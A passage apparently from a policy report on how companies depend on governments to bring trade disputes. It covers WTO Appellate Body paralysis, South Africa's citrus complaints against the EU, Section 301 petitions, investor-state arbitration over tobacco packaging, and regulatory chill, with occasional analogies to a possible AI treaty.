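The EU was still reporting to the Dispute Settlement Body on the biotech case in June 2026, nearly 20 years after the members adopted the ruling. In *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU announced the approval of another GM soybean and repeated its position that the ruling does not cover its approval system. EU member governments also voted that month on several other products, but reached no opinion for or against them.

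### The loss of the Appellate Body

The EC accepted the biotech ruling without an appeal. Since December 2019, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. Each appeal requires three members. The United States had blocked new appointments, which require consensus, until only one member remained, and that member's term ended in 2020. The other governments cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the ruling never becomes binding.

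Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Panama's appeal against Costa Rica is an example. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 such appeals, four in the past year, citing the head of the WTO's legal affairs division.

In late November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, and the United States again refused. The United States objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated, and had given 56 examples the month before. Members have started to discuss alternatives, including a rule that would make panel reports final.

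Governments still use the WTO's dispute system. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis. It also quotes Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, who called it a myth that the system had stopped functioning but admitted that a ruling under appeal "goes into the void". Her view has some support. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without appeal, and the parties resolved eight more disputes themselves. But such outcomes depend on the loser accepting the result or the parties reaching a settlement.

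Some governments have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, describes it as an effort by some WTO members to keep dispute settlement working. Participants promise in advance to take any appeal between them to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool hear the appeal, and their award binds the two sides without a vote by the other members.

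The arrangement covered 61 WTO members in March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The total includes the EU and its 27 member states. China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom are also on the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), but the United States is not.

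An exporter's chance of a final ruling therefore depends on whether both governments have joined the appeal arbitration arrangement. Peru and the EU have, so a new sardines case could be appealed and still reach a final ruling. Costa Rica has joined, but Panama is not listed as a member. If the biotech case started now, the EU would have to accept arbitration of any appeal against Canada. Over the same facts, it could still block a final ruling for the United States and Argentina by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

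Like an IPPC respondent, a WTO respondent can thus end up with a veto, but only after a panel has published its reasons. Costa Rica's growers can at least show the panel's report to customers and politicians.

### Article 13 and supermarket standards

Article 13 of the SPS Agreement makes each member fully responsible for observing the agreement, including for what its regional and local authorities do. When Tasmania banned salmon imports in 1999, a WTO panel treated the ban as Australia's. The duty is looser for non-governmental entities. Members must take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" to make sure these entities comply, and must not require or encourage them to act inconsistently with the agreement. Members may use private bodies to carry out their measures, such as inspections, only if those bodies comply.

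Governments disagree over whether these duties cover supermarkets. In 2005 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained in the SPS Committee about EurepGAP, a certification scheme that European retailers had created. Banana growers had to meet its requirements to sell to British supermarkets, even where those requirements went beyond European law. Such a requirement can close the market to a small grower with one large customer as effectively as an import ban. The EC answered that the scheme was private and that it had no grounds to object.

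The agreement's text gives some support to each side. Article 13 refers to non-governmental entities without excluding retailers, and a narrow reading would leave supermarkets free to impose limits that their government could not justify scientifically. But the agreement's definition of an SPS measure lists laws, decrees, regulations and similar instruments, most of which governments issue. It would also be odd to expect a shop to produce a risk assessment before it stops buying a brand of yoghurt. The SPS Agreement does not define a non-governmental body, although the WTO's agreement on technical barriers does.

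The SPS Committee agreed on five actions in 2011, the first of which was to develop a working definition of private standards. Some members worried that by accepting the proposed phrase "non-governmental entity", which also appears in Article 13, they would concede that the SPS Agreement applied to retailers. The drafting group suspended its work in 2015 without agreeing on a definition. No WTO panel has settled whether the SPS Agreement applies to retailers.

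A ruling for the banana growers might not have helped them much. Their government would have had to show that the respondent government had failed to take a reasonable measure available to it. That would be difficult where shops are free to choose their suppliers. The claim would be stronger if officials had encouraged the supermarkets to demand the stricter limits, because Article 13 directly forbids such encouragement.

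Either way, the supermarkets would not have been respondents. If an AI agreement copied Article 13, a government could face a complaint for failing to take reasonable steps to make a developer comply, but the developer would not have to answer it. The drafters would also need to say whether the duty covers private requirements, such as a cloud provider's refusal to host models that have not passed its own safety tests. The SPS Agreement's drafters left the same question open, and governments were still arguing about it 20 years later.

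## What can a company do when only its government can file?

A company that cannot file a complaint can ask its government to file one, and the company can supply the evidence and sometimes pay for the lawyers. South Africa's citrus growers have depended on their government in this way since 2010, first under the International Plant Protection Convention and later at the WTO. The government has brought three complaints against the EU over their fruit, and no independent body seems to have ruled on any of them.

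South Africa is the world's second-largest exporter of fresh citrus, after Spain, and the EU buys between 35% and 40% of those exports. The complaints concern two organisms that the EU wants to keep out of southern Europe's orchards. One is the fungus that causes citrus black spot, a disease that leaves dark marks on the rind. The other is the false codling moth, which comes from sub-Saharan Africa and whose larvae feed inside the fruit.

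### Black spot under the IPPC

South Africa opened its IPPC dispute over black spot in 2010. According to IPPC's *South Africa and EU*, the web page for case 10ZAF01, South Africa claimed that the EU's measures were stricter than the risk from imported fruit justified, and several years of talks had not settled the matter.

The scientific question is whether fruit can start an outbreak. The fungus spreads through the air from infected leaves on the orchard floor, but spores on the fruit travel only short distances in water. South Africa therefore argues that commercially packed fruit without leaves poses no risk to plants. For fruit to start an outbreak, someone in Europe would have to throw infected peel under a citrus tree, and rain would have to splash the spores onto the tree at the right moment. The EU will not rule this out because so much fruit arrives each year.

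The two sides held a formal consultation on 26 February 2013. IPPC (2013) described several hours of productive discussion with a facilitator and cited the meeting as evidence that the procedure could be valuable. The main result was a delay. The European Commission asked South Africa to wait while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and plant health, finished assessing the risk. South Africa agreed to take no further steps under the IPPC or elsewhere in the meantime, according to the IPPC Secretariat's *Dispute avoidance and settlement cases* (2015). The growers therefore also lost the WTO route for about a year while they waited for EFSA's report.

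EFSA concluded in an opinion published on 21 February 2014 that the EU needed stronger import measures against black spot. South Africa rejected that conclusion, and in November 2014 it formally asked FAO's Director-General to take the dispute further.

The Secretariat had already begun to look for members of an expert committee. IPPC's *Call for Experts* (2014), issued that September, gave five weeks for nominations. After reviewing the candidates, the Secretariat decided that too few were neutral and prepared a second call. This problem is predictable with a disease that few people study, because most specialists probably work either in countries that export citrus or for authorities trying to keep the fungus out.

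The Secretariat sent both governments draft terms of reference in February 2015, and they began to negotiate changes. The Secretariat admitted that the process was slower and more cumbersome than it had expected, but hoped for an expert opinion by the end of the year.

The IPPC experts do not seem to have published an opinion. When South Africa took the black spot dispute to the WTO in 2024, its government cited more than 20 years of engagement with the EU. Neither South Africa nor the EU, in its reply, mentioned a finding by the experts, though the side it favoured would have had good reason to.

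### Two complaints at the WTO

The EU tightened its black-spot rules in April 2022 and introduced emergency rules on the moth that June. It had previously accepted South Africa's "systems approach" to the moth, which combines pest control in the orchard with inspections and moderate cooling so that no single step has to remove the whole risk. The new moth rules required exporters to keep oranges at two degrees Celsius or lower for 25 days, according to TRT World's *Battle of oranges*.

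The Citrus Growers' Association of Southern Africa (CGA) said more than 1,000 containers were already at sea on their way to Europe when the rules took effect. Daily Maverick's *SA feels the squeeze in dispute with WTO over citrus regulatory measures* (2025), an op-ed by the law professor Franziska Sucker and the trade consultant Biandri Joubert, refers to dozens of containers stopped at EU ports. The CGA's figure may include fruit that was only delayed. The government negotiated a temporary deal in August to release the stranded fruit.

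South Africa requested WTO consultations over the moth rules (DS613) in July 2022, weeks after the EU adopted them. The two sides met in September, and South Africa could have asked for a panel soon afterwards, but it waited until June 2024. The black-spot case (DS624) moved faster. South Africa requested consultations on 15 April 2024, held them on 14 May and asked for a panel the next month. The EU blocked both panel requests on 24 June, as it was entitled to do once in each case, and WTO members established the panels on 26 July.

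The government's estimate of when the panel would rule changed within weeks. In June, the South African government told growers in *South Africa's cases against EU Citrus measures move forward at WTO* (2024) that a panel usually reports after nine months. In July, the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition gave an average of 18 months in *Trade, Industry and Competition on South Africa's cases against EU citrus measures* (2024), which would have meant a ruling around January 2026.

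In August 2025, over a year after WTO members had established the panels, nobody had yet been appointed to them, Sucker and Joubert wrote in Daily Maverick. Either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose the panellists, as in the biotech case, so the EU could not have caused this delay alone. The growers could not make that request, and South Africa presumably had not. It may have preferred to keep negotiating, or seen little point in rushing to get a ruling that the EU could appeal to an Appellate Body with no members.

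Before the 2026 season, FreshPlaza's *South Africa citrus exports reach 203.7 million cartons* still described the issue as unresolved. Neither case appeared to have produced a ruling by November 2026.

### Who is right about the fruit?

South Africa accepts that the EU may protect its own orchards but argues that the rules lack sufficient scientific evidence, restrict trade more than necessary and treat similar countries differently. Sucker and Joubert, who largely support South Africa's complaint, point out that inspectors have found few moth larvae and that EFSA did not directly recommend compulsory cold treatment. The EU also removed Israel from the scope of the moth rules without explanation. It temporarily exempted Brazil, Uruguay and Zimbabwe from some black-spot conditions that still applied to South Africa, although the risks were comparable.

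In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 June 2024* (2024), the EU maintains that its measures are "entirely justified". It has risk assessments by its own scientific agency, which the governments with national bans lacked in the biotech case. Inspectors have also found moth larvae in South African fruit. A small number of finds could mean that the old system worked well, but inspectors open only a sample of the fruit, and a pest that gets established may be impossible to eradicate.

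Spanish growers would bear much of the cost if that happened. They had campaigned for compulsory cold treatment before the EU adopted it, and they point out that South Africa already chills citrus bound for the United States and China to protect against the same moth. That is good evidence that exporters can comply, but it does not show that cold treatment is necessary if a cheaper method works almost as well. Long chilling can also damage some varieties.

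Spain also competes with South Africa, so its growers gain from stricter rules even if the rules do little to stop pests. Both sets of rules took effect in the European off-season, which Sucker and Joubert see as a sign of protectionism. The timing is weak evidence, because most South African fruit arrives in those months and a genuine plant-health rule would have to apply then too. The unequal treatment of other exporting countries is harder to explain on plant-health grounds. EFSA has not accepted that black spot is established anywhere in the EU, but researchers have reported traces of the fungus in Italy and Portugal, where local growers face looser controls than importers do.

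Spain's growers cannot be parties to the WTO cases either. Intercitrus, which represents the Spanish citrus industry, met the head of trade policy at Spain's economy ministry to discuss what the government should do about the panels, according to FreshPlaza's *Intercitrus discusses the WTO panel on phytosanitary measures for South Africa*. The respondent is the EU, which conducts trade disputes for its members, so the growers have to persuade their government to persuade the European Commission.

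### What the growers did, and what the delay cost them

The CGA has supplied much of what the government, as claimant, would normally have to prepare itself. A levy on exported cartons supports the CGA's research company, Citrus Research International, which studies both pests. Much of the scientific data in the dispute comes from South African researchers.

The growers also had access to senior politicians. According to TRT World's *Bitter battle* (2023), President Cyril Ramaphosa complained about the citrus rules to Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, in 2023 and asked him to argue against protectionism within the EU. When South Africa requested the panels, two ministries and the CGA issued a joint statement in which the association's chief executive warned of severe losses of revenue and jobs. The July statement came from the government alone, but it quoted him again and listed a contact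 at a private communications firm alongside two ministry officials.

Neither statement disclosed who was paying for the lawyers. The CGA may have contributed, as industry groups in other countries have done, but the government still controlled the dispute. It agreed to wait for EFSA in 2013 and let 21 months pass between the moth consultations and the request for a panel. It could also settle on terms the growers disliked.

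The government estimated in 2024 that complying with both sets of rules cost R3.7 billion a year. Industry estimates since then have been close to R4 billion, or about $210 million. At those rates, the four seasons from 2023 to 2026 cost growers R15–16 billion, around $800 million, and more than half of that came after WTO members had established the panels. The total may be too high, because the industry produced the estimates and some of the spending, such as on new cold stores, does not recur every year. Even if South Africa wins, the EU is unlikely to pay the growers back.

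In 2025, the estimate was about R56 ($3) per 15-kilogram carton sent to the EU. Large exporters can spread the cost of cold stores and certification over more fruit. Small farms account for over a third of South Africa's citrus exports, according to Sucker and Joubert. A 2024 opinion piece in Daily Maverick arguing the growers' case described extreme financial stress among more than 120 emerging black growers.

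The industry as a whole has kept growing despite the rules. It exported a record 203 million-plus cartons in 2025, up 22% on the previous year, and about 71 million of them went to the EU. Daily Maverick's *SA citrus exports fall short of record* (2026) reports that exports slipped only slightly in 2026, to 201 million cartons. The CGA called the season highly unprofitable, but blamed war in the Middle East, fuel prices, floods and port delays. The EU's rules are expensive, but warnings that they would destroy the industry have not come true so far.

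### Petitions to a government

In South Africa, the growers depended on political access. In the United States and the EU, companies can also use formal procedures to request a trade complaint, and officials must answer.

In the United States, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government act against foreign practices that break trade agreements or unreasonably burden American commerce. Any "interested person", including a company or a union, can file a petition with the US Trade Representative (USTR). USTR has 45 days to decide whether to investigate and must publish its reasons if it refuses. If it investigates an alleged breach of a trade agreement, it must consult the foreign government and, if that fails, use the agreement's dispute procedure. USTR, rather than the petitioner, chooses which claims to bring and how to argue them.

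In 2010 the United Steelworkers, a union, filed a petition of more than 5,000 pages accusing China of unfairly supporting several green industries. USTR investigated, then took one part of the petition, on subsidies for wind-turbine makers, to WTO consultations. China ended the subsidy programme the next year without the dispute going to a panel. Most of the rest of the petition did not lead to a WTO case.

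USTR can also investigate without a petition, and Section 301 can lead to tariffs without any WTO ruling. South African exporters faced one such investigation in 2026. According to AmCham South Africa's *Information on Section 301 Tariff Investigation* (2026), USTR concluded that 54 economies, including South Africa, had no explicit ban on importing goods made with forced labour, and it proposed a 12.5% tariff on such countries. USTR invited written comments and held hearings, but taking part did not make an exporter a party to a dispute before an independent body.

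Under the EU's equivalent, the Trade Barriers Regulation of 1994, an industry association or a single company can complain to the European Commission about a foreign trade barrier. The Commission normally has 45 days to decide whether the complaint is admissible. But the complainant must show harm to a whole sector or region, or to the EU economy, not just to itself. A small software firm shut out of a foreign market could fail this test even if the government that excluded it had plainly broken a treaty.

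Companies can challenge the Commission's refusals in the EU courts, which gives them more leverage than US petitioners have. When the United States put retaliatory tariffs on French mustard in the dispute over hormone-treated beef, French mustard makers complained to the Commission. It investigated, then closed the matter because it saw no EU interest in going further. The mustard makers challenged that decision, but an EU court upheld it in 2004. The court was willing to review the Commission's reasoning but left the Commission wide discretion to decide what was in the EU's interest.

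The regulation worked much better for Irish songwriters. In 1997 their collecting society complained about a US law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The Commission took the complaint to the WTO and won in 2000. The United States did not change the law, but in 2003 it agreed to pay $3.3 million into a fund for European music-rights societies. The money covered only three years. In June 2024 the United States was still filing status reports on the case, according to EEAS, and the EU was still asking for a solution.

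### Kodak and Fuji

In May 1995 Kodak, then the leading American maker of photographic film, filed a Section 301 petition arguing that the Japanese government had helped Fuji, Kodak's rival, keep foreign film out of Japan's wholesale and retail networks. Fuji published a long rebuttal accusing Kodak of rewriting history. By the time a WTO panel was set up, the companies' lawyers had already argued much of the case.

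USTR accepted the petition and took the complaint to the WTO in 1996. The formal parties were the United States and Japan, but both governments relied heavily on material from the companies and their lawyers. The legal fees reportedly came to more than $10 million.

The United States could not claim against Fuji, so it had to show that Japan's government was responsible for the closed market. It relied on decades of official guidance to the industry, a law on large shops and limits on sales promotions. In 1998 the panel rejected the claims. It accepted that private conduct can count as a government measure if the government is sufficiently involved, but was not persuaded that the Japanese measures had upset the competitive position American film could have expected. The United States did not appeal.

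Kodak had a government willing to file and could afford excellent lawyers, but it still had to recast a complaint about a competitor as a complaint about a state. A developer that accused a foreign rival of breaking an AI agreement would have the same difficulty if only states could file.

### Lawyers and unsolicited briefs

The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer interviewed officials, lawyers and business groups for *Defending Interests* (2003), a book on how companies and governments work together in WTO cases. He calls these arrangements public–private partnerships. Only governments have standing, but they often lack detailed knowledge of a market. Companies have that knowledge, and money for lawyers.

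Shaffer found that industry usually took the initiative in Washington, where companies hired trade lawyers and put pressure on officials through Congress. In Brussels, the Commission more often had to look for complaints, because European companies were less used to bringing them and some did not want to antagonize a foreign government. Companies could also use quieter methods instead of the EU's formal procedure, such as talking to a national ministry.

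Shaffer later studied Brazil with Michelle Ratton Sanchez and Barbara Rosenberg in *The Trials of Winning at the WTO* (2008). Brazil's foreign ministry had set up a specialist unit for disputes and worked closely with industry. When Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies, Brazilian cotton growers paid for outside lawyers. Brazil won and obtained permission to retaliate. To avoid retaliation, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector, and in 2014 it paid a further $300 million to end the dispute. This unusually good outcome depended on Brazil being able to threaten American exports, and South Africa would find it harder to threaten the EU.

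Private lawyers can also attend hearings as part of a government's delegation. In 1997 a panel in a dispute over the EC's banana imports excluded the private lawyers working for Saint Lucia, but the Appellate Body admitted them on appeal because a government may choose its own delegation. A country with few trade lawyers may be unable to take part without outside help. Since 2001 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva has offered developing countries subsidized legal help, which makes them less dependent on industry money. Whoever pays the lawyers, the government is the client in the WTO case and can ignore the company's advice.

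A company that wants to address the panel directly can send an unsolicited brief, as the private individual did in the sardines case. The Appellate Body decided in 1998, in a dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, that panels may accept such briefs. In a later case about duties on British steel, two American steel associations sent briefs to the Appellate Body, which confirmed that it could consider them but found no need to.

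In 2000, in a dispute over France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body tried to organize the filing of unsolicited briefs by inviting outsiders to apply for permission. Many WTO members objected because governments that were not parties or third parties in a case had no comparable right to be heard. The Appellate Body turned down all 17 applications. The biotech panel accepted three unsolicited briefs but found no need to use them.

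An industry brief did matter in the dispute over Australian salmon. A group of fishermen and processors in South Australia wrote to the panel that Australia was treating imported bait fish more leniently than imported salmon. The panel put the letter on the record because it bore directly on a claim that Canada had already made. The group had supplied evidence against its own government, which was very unlikely to submit it.

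A company with a friendly government is better off having its material attached to the government's submission, because the panel then has to consider that material.

| Route | What the company decides | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | What to ask for and whom to approach | The government need not reply |
| US petition | The allegations and evidence it presents | USTR can refuse, or pursue only some of the claims |
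| EU complaint | The allegations and evidence it presents | The Commission can find no EU interest |
| Paying for lawyers | How much expertise the government gets | The government can reject their advice or settle |
| Unsolicited brief | Every word of it | The panel can ignore it |

### Which companies benefit, and what governments gain

These routes work best for large companies and well-organized industries with a lot at stake in one foreign market. Kodak could pay for the research behind its petition, and the CGA can spread its costs over a whole industry. A small exporter without a strong association may lose a larger share of its income and still fail to interest a ministry. The routes also do little for a company whose own government caused the problem, or whose complaint would hurt a more influential industry at home. An AI start-up would probably struggle to get as much attention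 from its government as a leading developer does.

Governments can use their control over complaints to protect other interests. Trading partners have criticized South Africa for restricting poultry imports, and Sucker and Joubert point out in Daily Maverick that its challenge to the EU over citrus puts its own rules under scrutiny. If South Africa persuades a panel to demand stronger evidence for import restrictions, the government of a poultry-exporting country could use the same ruling against it. A citrus company with standing to file its own complaint would have little reason to consider that risk.

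The government also has to weigh citrus against the rest of its relations with the EU. This matters more as access to the American market becomes less certain. *Agoa exit puts SA citrus and US supply-chain jobs at risk* (Mahlaka, 2026) reports that Washington plans to remove South Africa in 2027 from the programme that gives many African goods duty-free entry. South Africa may therefore push harder for European sales, or it may decide that antagonizing the EU is too risky. Either choice could hurt some growers even if it is reasonable for the country.

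Filtering can also improve the quality of cases. By most counts, claimants win on at least one point in roughly nine out of ten WTO cases that reach a ruling, probably in part because governments drop weak complaints. Governments also drop strong complaints for political reasons, but those don't appear in the statistics, so the success rate cannot show how well governments filter complaints.

The government filter also lets through some complaints that mainly serve one company. In 1994 Chiquita, an American fruit company that grew most of its bananas in Latin America, petitioned USTR about the EC's import rules. The United States exported almost no bananas, but it brought a WTO case alongside several Latin American governments, and the Appellate Body confirmed that it had the right to do so. The United States won and in 1999 imposed 100% tariffs on $191 million worth of European goods, including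 handbags and bed linen.

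## Where can companies bring a case in their own name, and what has followed?

More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, and most let a company bring a claim against a foreign government in its own name. Chiquita needed the US government to bring its banana case, but it might not have if the complaint had been about the treatment of its own plantations or warehouses abroad. Two less familiar agreements give companies narrower rights. One lets exporters seek a fast review of disputes with the firms that inspect their goods, and the other lets deep-sea mining companies sue the international body that regulates them.

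### How investor–state arbitration works

Arbitrators can decide a dispute only if both sides have consented. In investor–state arbitration, the government usually consents years in advance, in a treaty clause. *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses* (2026), a note on a recent ruling by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, calls this a standing offer to arbitrate. The investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. The government cannot then withdraw its consent to avoid the case, and the investor does not need its home government's approval.

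The main institution for these cases is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. It registered 60 cases in the year to June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). Investors relied on bilateral investment treaties in 62% of them, on other treaties in 24% and on contracts with the government in 8%. Under the convention that created ICSID, an investor's home government may not take up a claim that the investor has taken to arbitration, unless the other government ignores the award. This rule was meant to keep investment disputes from becoming disputes between states.

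A state's consent to arbitration can reach further than a treaty's drafters expected. An investor with Georgian and British nationality wanted to sue Georgia under its treaty with the United Kingdom, which offers only ICSID arbitration. ICSID does not accept claims by individuals against a state whose nationality they hold. But the UK treaty has a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises to treat British investors no worse than investors from third countries, and Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg offers arbitration outside ICSID. In 2026 Sweden's Supreme Court let the investor use that offer. The court relied on the wording of the UK treaty, which expressly applies the clause to the article on disputes.

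To win, a claimant has to show that it is a national of the other treaty state and made an investment the treaty protects. Most treaties define investments broadly enough to include shares, licences and trademarks. The claimant must also show that the government broke a promise in the treaty. Governments usually promise not to expropriate without compensation, not to discriminate against foreigners, and to give investors "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals have disagreed for decades about the meaning of that last phrase. Some have limited it to protection from arbitrary or abusive conduct, while others have also protected expectations that the government created. The claimant also has to prove its loss.

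These rules remove several obstacles that companies faced under espousal. Most treaties do not require a company to try the local courts first. Shareholders can usually claim for harm to the company they own, so the Belgian shareholders in the Barcelona Traction case would probably not need Canada to bring a claim today. But the requirement to have an investment still excludes many companies. A South African citrus grower who ships fruit to Rotterdam but owns nothing in the EU would have no claim. In 2013 a tribunal dismissed claims by Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, against the United States, largely because Apotex was an exporter with no investment there. A developer that sells access to an AI model from abroad, without a local subsidiary or data centre, could have the same problem.

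Each side normally chooses one of the three arbitrators, and the two sides or an outside institution choose the president. Supporters think this gives both sides confidence in the tribunal. Critics object that arbitrators depend on future appointments and that only investors can start cases. The same arbitrators also often serve in multiple cases. For example, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, whom Philip Morris appointed in its case against Australia, now presides over Huawei's case against Sweden.

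Tribunals usually award the investor money and rarely order a government to repeal a law. The money can cover past losses, which WTO cases do not compensate. UNCTAD's *Energy supply and extractives* (2025), a note from the UN's trade and development body, puts the average claim between 2015 and 2024 at $981.8 million and the average award to successful investors at $230 million, before interest. ICSID member states must enforce the financial part of its awards as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. Collecting the money can still take years, as investors in Spanish solar power have found.

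### Tobacco packaging before an investment tribunal and the WTO

On 29 April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. The law, which Parliament passed in November 2011, banned logos and brand colours. It left the brand name in a standard typeface on a drab brown pack with large health warnings.

Tobacco companies challenged the law in Australia's High Court and lost in 2012. Philip Morris also wanted to bring an investment claim, but its Australian subsidiary could not bring a treaty claim against its own country. The group's American parent could not either, because the trade agreement between Australia and the United States has no investor–state arbitration. Australia had an investment treaty with Hong Kong, where the group owned Philip Morris Asia. In February 2011, ten months after the government's announcement, the group made Philip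 Morris Asia the owner of its Australian business.

Philip Morris Asia gave its first notice of the dispute that June. *Philip Morris v Australia award released* (Williams, 2016) dates the formal notice of arbitration to 21 November 2011, the day Parliament passed the law. The company argued that the law substantially reduced the value of its investments. It asked for compensation and a declaration, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd (HK) v Commonwealth of Australia* (2016).

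Australia persuaded the tribunal to deal with some of its objections before considering the law itself. One was that Philip Morris Asia had bought the shares too late. This failed because the purchase came before the law existed, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute that follows investment cases. The objection that succeeded was abuse of right. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia v Australia*, the tribunal found that the main purpose of the restructuring, and perhaps its only purpose, was to gain treaty protection for a claim against plain packaging. The dispute was already foreseeable when the restructuring took place. The three arbitrators unanimously dismissed the case in December 2015, without deciding whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

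A company may still arrange its ownership to gain treaty protection, as long as it does so before a particular dispute is foreseeable. If Philip Morris had moved the shares to Hong Kong in 2005, Australia would probably have had to defend the law on its merits.

At the WTO, Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia filed complaints against Australia between March 2012 and September 2013. Ukraine exported almost no tobacco to Australia and later dropped out. British American Tobacco acknowledged helping Ukraine and Honduras with their legal costs, and Philip Morris supported the Dominican Republic. The companies could therefore take part in both sets of proceedings, although a company was formally a party to only one.

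The claimant governments relied mainly on two rules. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade bars product rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property bars members from "unjustifiably" encumbering the use of a trademark with special requirements. The claimants proposed alternatives such as higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes. In June 2018 the panel concluded that plain packaging, together with Australia's other tobacco rules, could and did help reduce smoking, and that the claimants had not shown that their alternatives would help as much. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body upheld Australia's victory in June 2020. It had been unable to take new cases for six months, but it could still decide this one because it had already heard it.

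| | Philip Morris Asia v. Australia | The WTO cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | A Hong Kong company | Five governments, of which four stayed to the end |
| First step to main result | June 2011 to December 2015 | March 2012 to June 2020 |
| Ground of decision | Abuse of right by the company | Health benefits, trade effects and trademarks |
| What Australia stood to lose | Mainly money | The packaging law, or trade through retaliation |
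| Cost to Australia | Almost A$24 million, half of it recovered | No total comparable to the arbitration figure |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Law upheld |

The investment case ended sooner than the WTO case only because the tribunal never reached the merits. The decision on costs did not come until 2017, and Australian taxpayers were left with a bill of about A$12 million for defeating a claim the tribunal considered abusive. The WTO case took eight years but gave Australia and other governments considering plain packaging a ruling on the policy itself. The law stayed in force throughout both cases.

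Uruguay did get a ruling on the merits from an investment tribunal. In 2010, Philip Morris companies brought a claim under Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland, objecting to health warnings that covered 80% of the pack and to a rule that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand. They eventually asked for about $22 million. In 2016 the tribunal upheld both measures, giving the government considerable discretion in public health, though one of the three arbitrators dissented over the single-version rule. The tribunal ordered the companies to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs of about $10 million. Michael Bloomberg's foundation also helped fund Uruguay's defence. A small country without a wealthy supporter might have found it harder to defend the case for six years.

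### Do investor claims deter regulation?

Governments won all these tobacco cases, but a pending claim can delay regulation, including in countries not involved in the case. Lawyers call this regulatory chill. Opponents of investor–state arbitration often cited the Australian case as an example.

New Zealand provides better evidence of delay than Australia, which went ahead with its law. In February 2013 New Zealand's government decided to introduce plain packaging but said it would wait for the outcome of the challenges to Australia's law. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, after both Philip Morris awards had come out, and it took effect in March 2018. Ministers linked the delay of roughly three years to litigation. It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the investment claim, because the WTO complaints were also pending. But New Zealand passed its law almost two years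 before the WTO panel reported, which suggests that the investment cases mattered more. By contrast, Ireland and the United Kingdom legislated in 2015 without waiting for a ruling from either forum.

Systematic studies, which have to look for rules that governments delayed or did not make, reach different conclusions.

Christine Côté's doctoral thesis *A Chilling Effect?* (2014) compared countries' health, safety and environmental rules with their exposure to investment treaties and claims, and surveyed Canadian regulators. She found no clear sign that the treaties or claims deterred regulation, and many of the regulators knew little about the treaties. But officials who draft rules may not know about legal advice that stopped other proposals earlier, and a single important delay may not show up in broad counts of regulations.

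Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed about 50 current and former Ontario government insiders for *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (2016) and reported that ministries had changed their review process to take account of trade and investment obligations. Interviews can reveal decisions that never became public, but it is hard to know how typical those decisions are or whether a ministry would have dropped a proposal anyway.

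Carolina Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) is the study most relevant to tobacco. Using data on many countries' tobacco policies, she found that governments tended to delay the kinds of measure that investors were challenging elsewhere, but not tobacco control in general. Tarald Berge and Axel Berger (2021) found that investor claims slowed environmental regulation in states with capable bureaucracies. One explanation is that a ministry needs good lawyers to notice a legal risk. Both studies rely on statistical comparisons, and countries that draw claims may differ in other ways from those that do not.

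Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that a pending claim can delay similar measures in some countries. They do not show that investment treaties suppress health and environmental regulation everywhere. Deterring a measure may be desirable when it is discriminatory or a pretext for taking a company's property.

UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) counts 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, with at least 56 filed that year. Annual filings since 2022 have stayed below the levels of 2015 to 2021. In UNCTAD's breakdowns of concluded cases in recent years, governments won a little under 40% and investors won damages in a little under 30%. The parties settled about a fifth, and most of the others ended without a decision. These figures don't capture everything that has followed from letting companies bring cases. A settlement may include an unannounced change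 in policy, and the count excludes threats that persuade a government before a company files. Some arbitrations also remain entirely confidential.

### Huawei against Sweden

Huawei's claim tests how these rules apply to a government's decision about a technology's security. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred mobile operators from using the Chinese company's equipment in new 5G networks and required them to remove its existing equipment from core functions by January 2025. The regulator relied on advice from the Swedish security service. Huawei denied that it was a security risk and challenged the ban in the Swedish courts. TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reports that Huawei lost twice in those courts.

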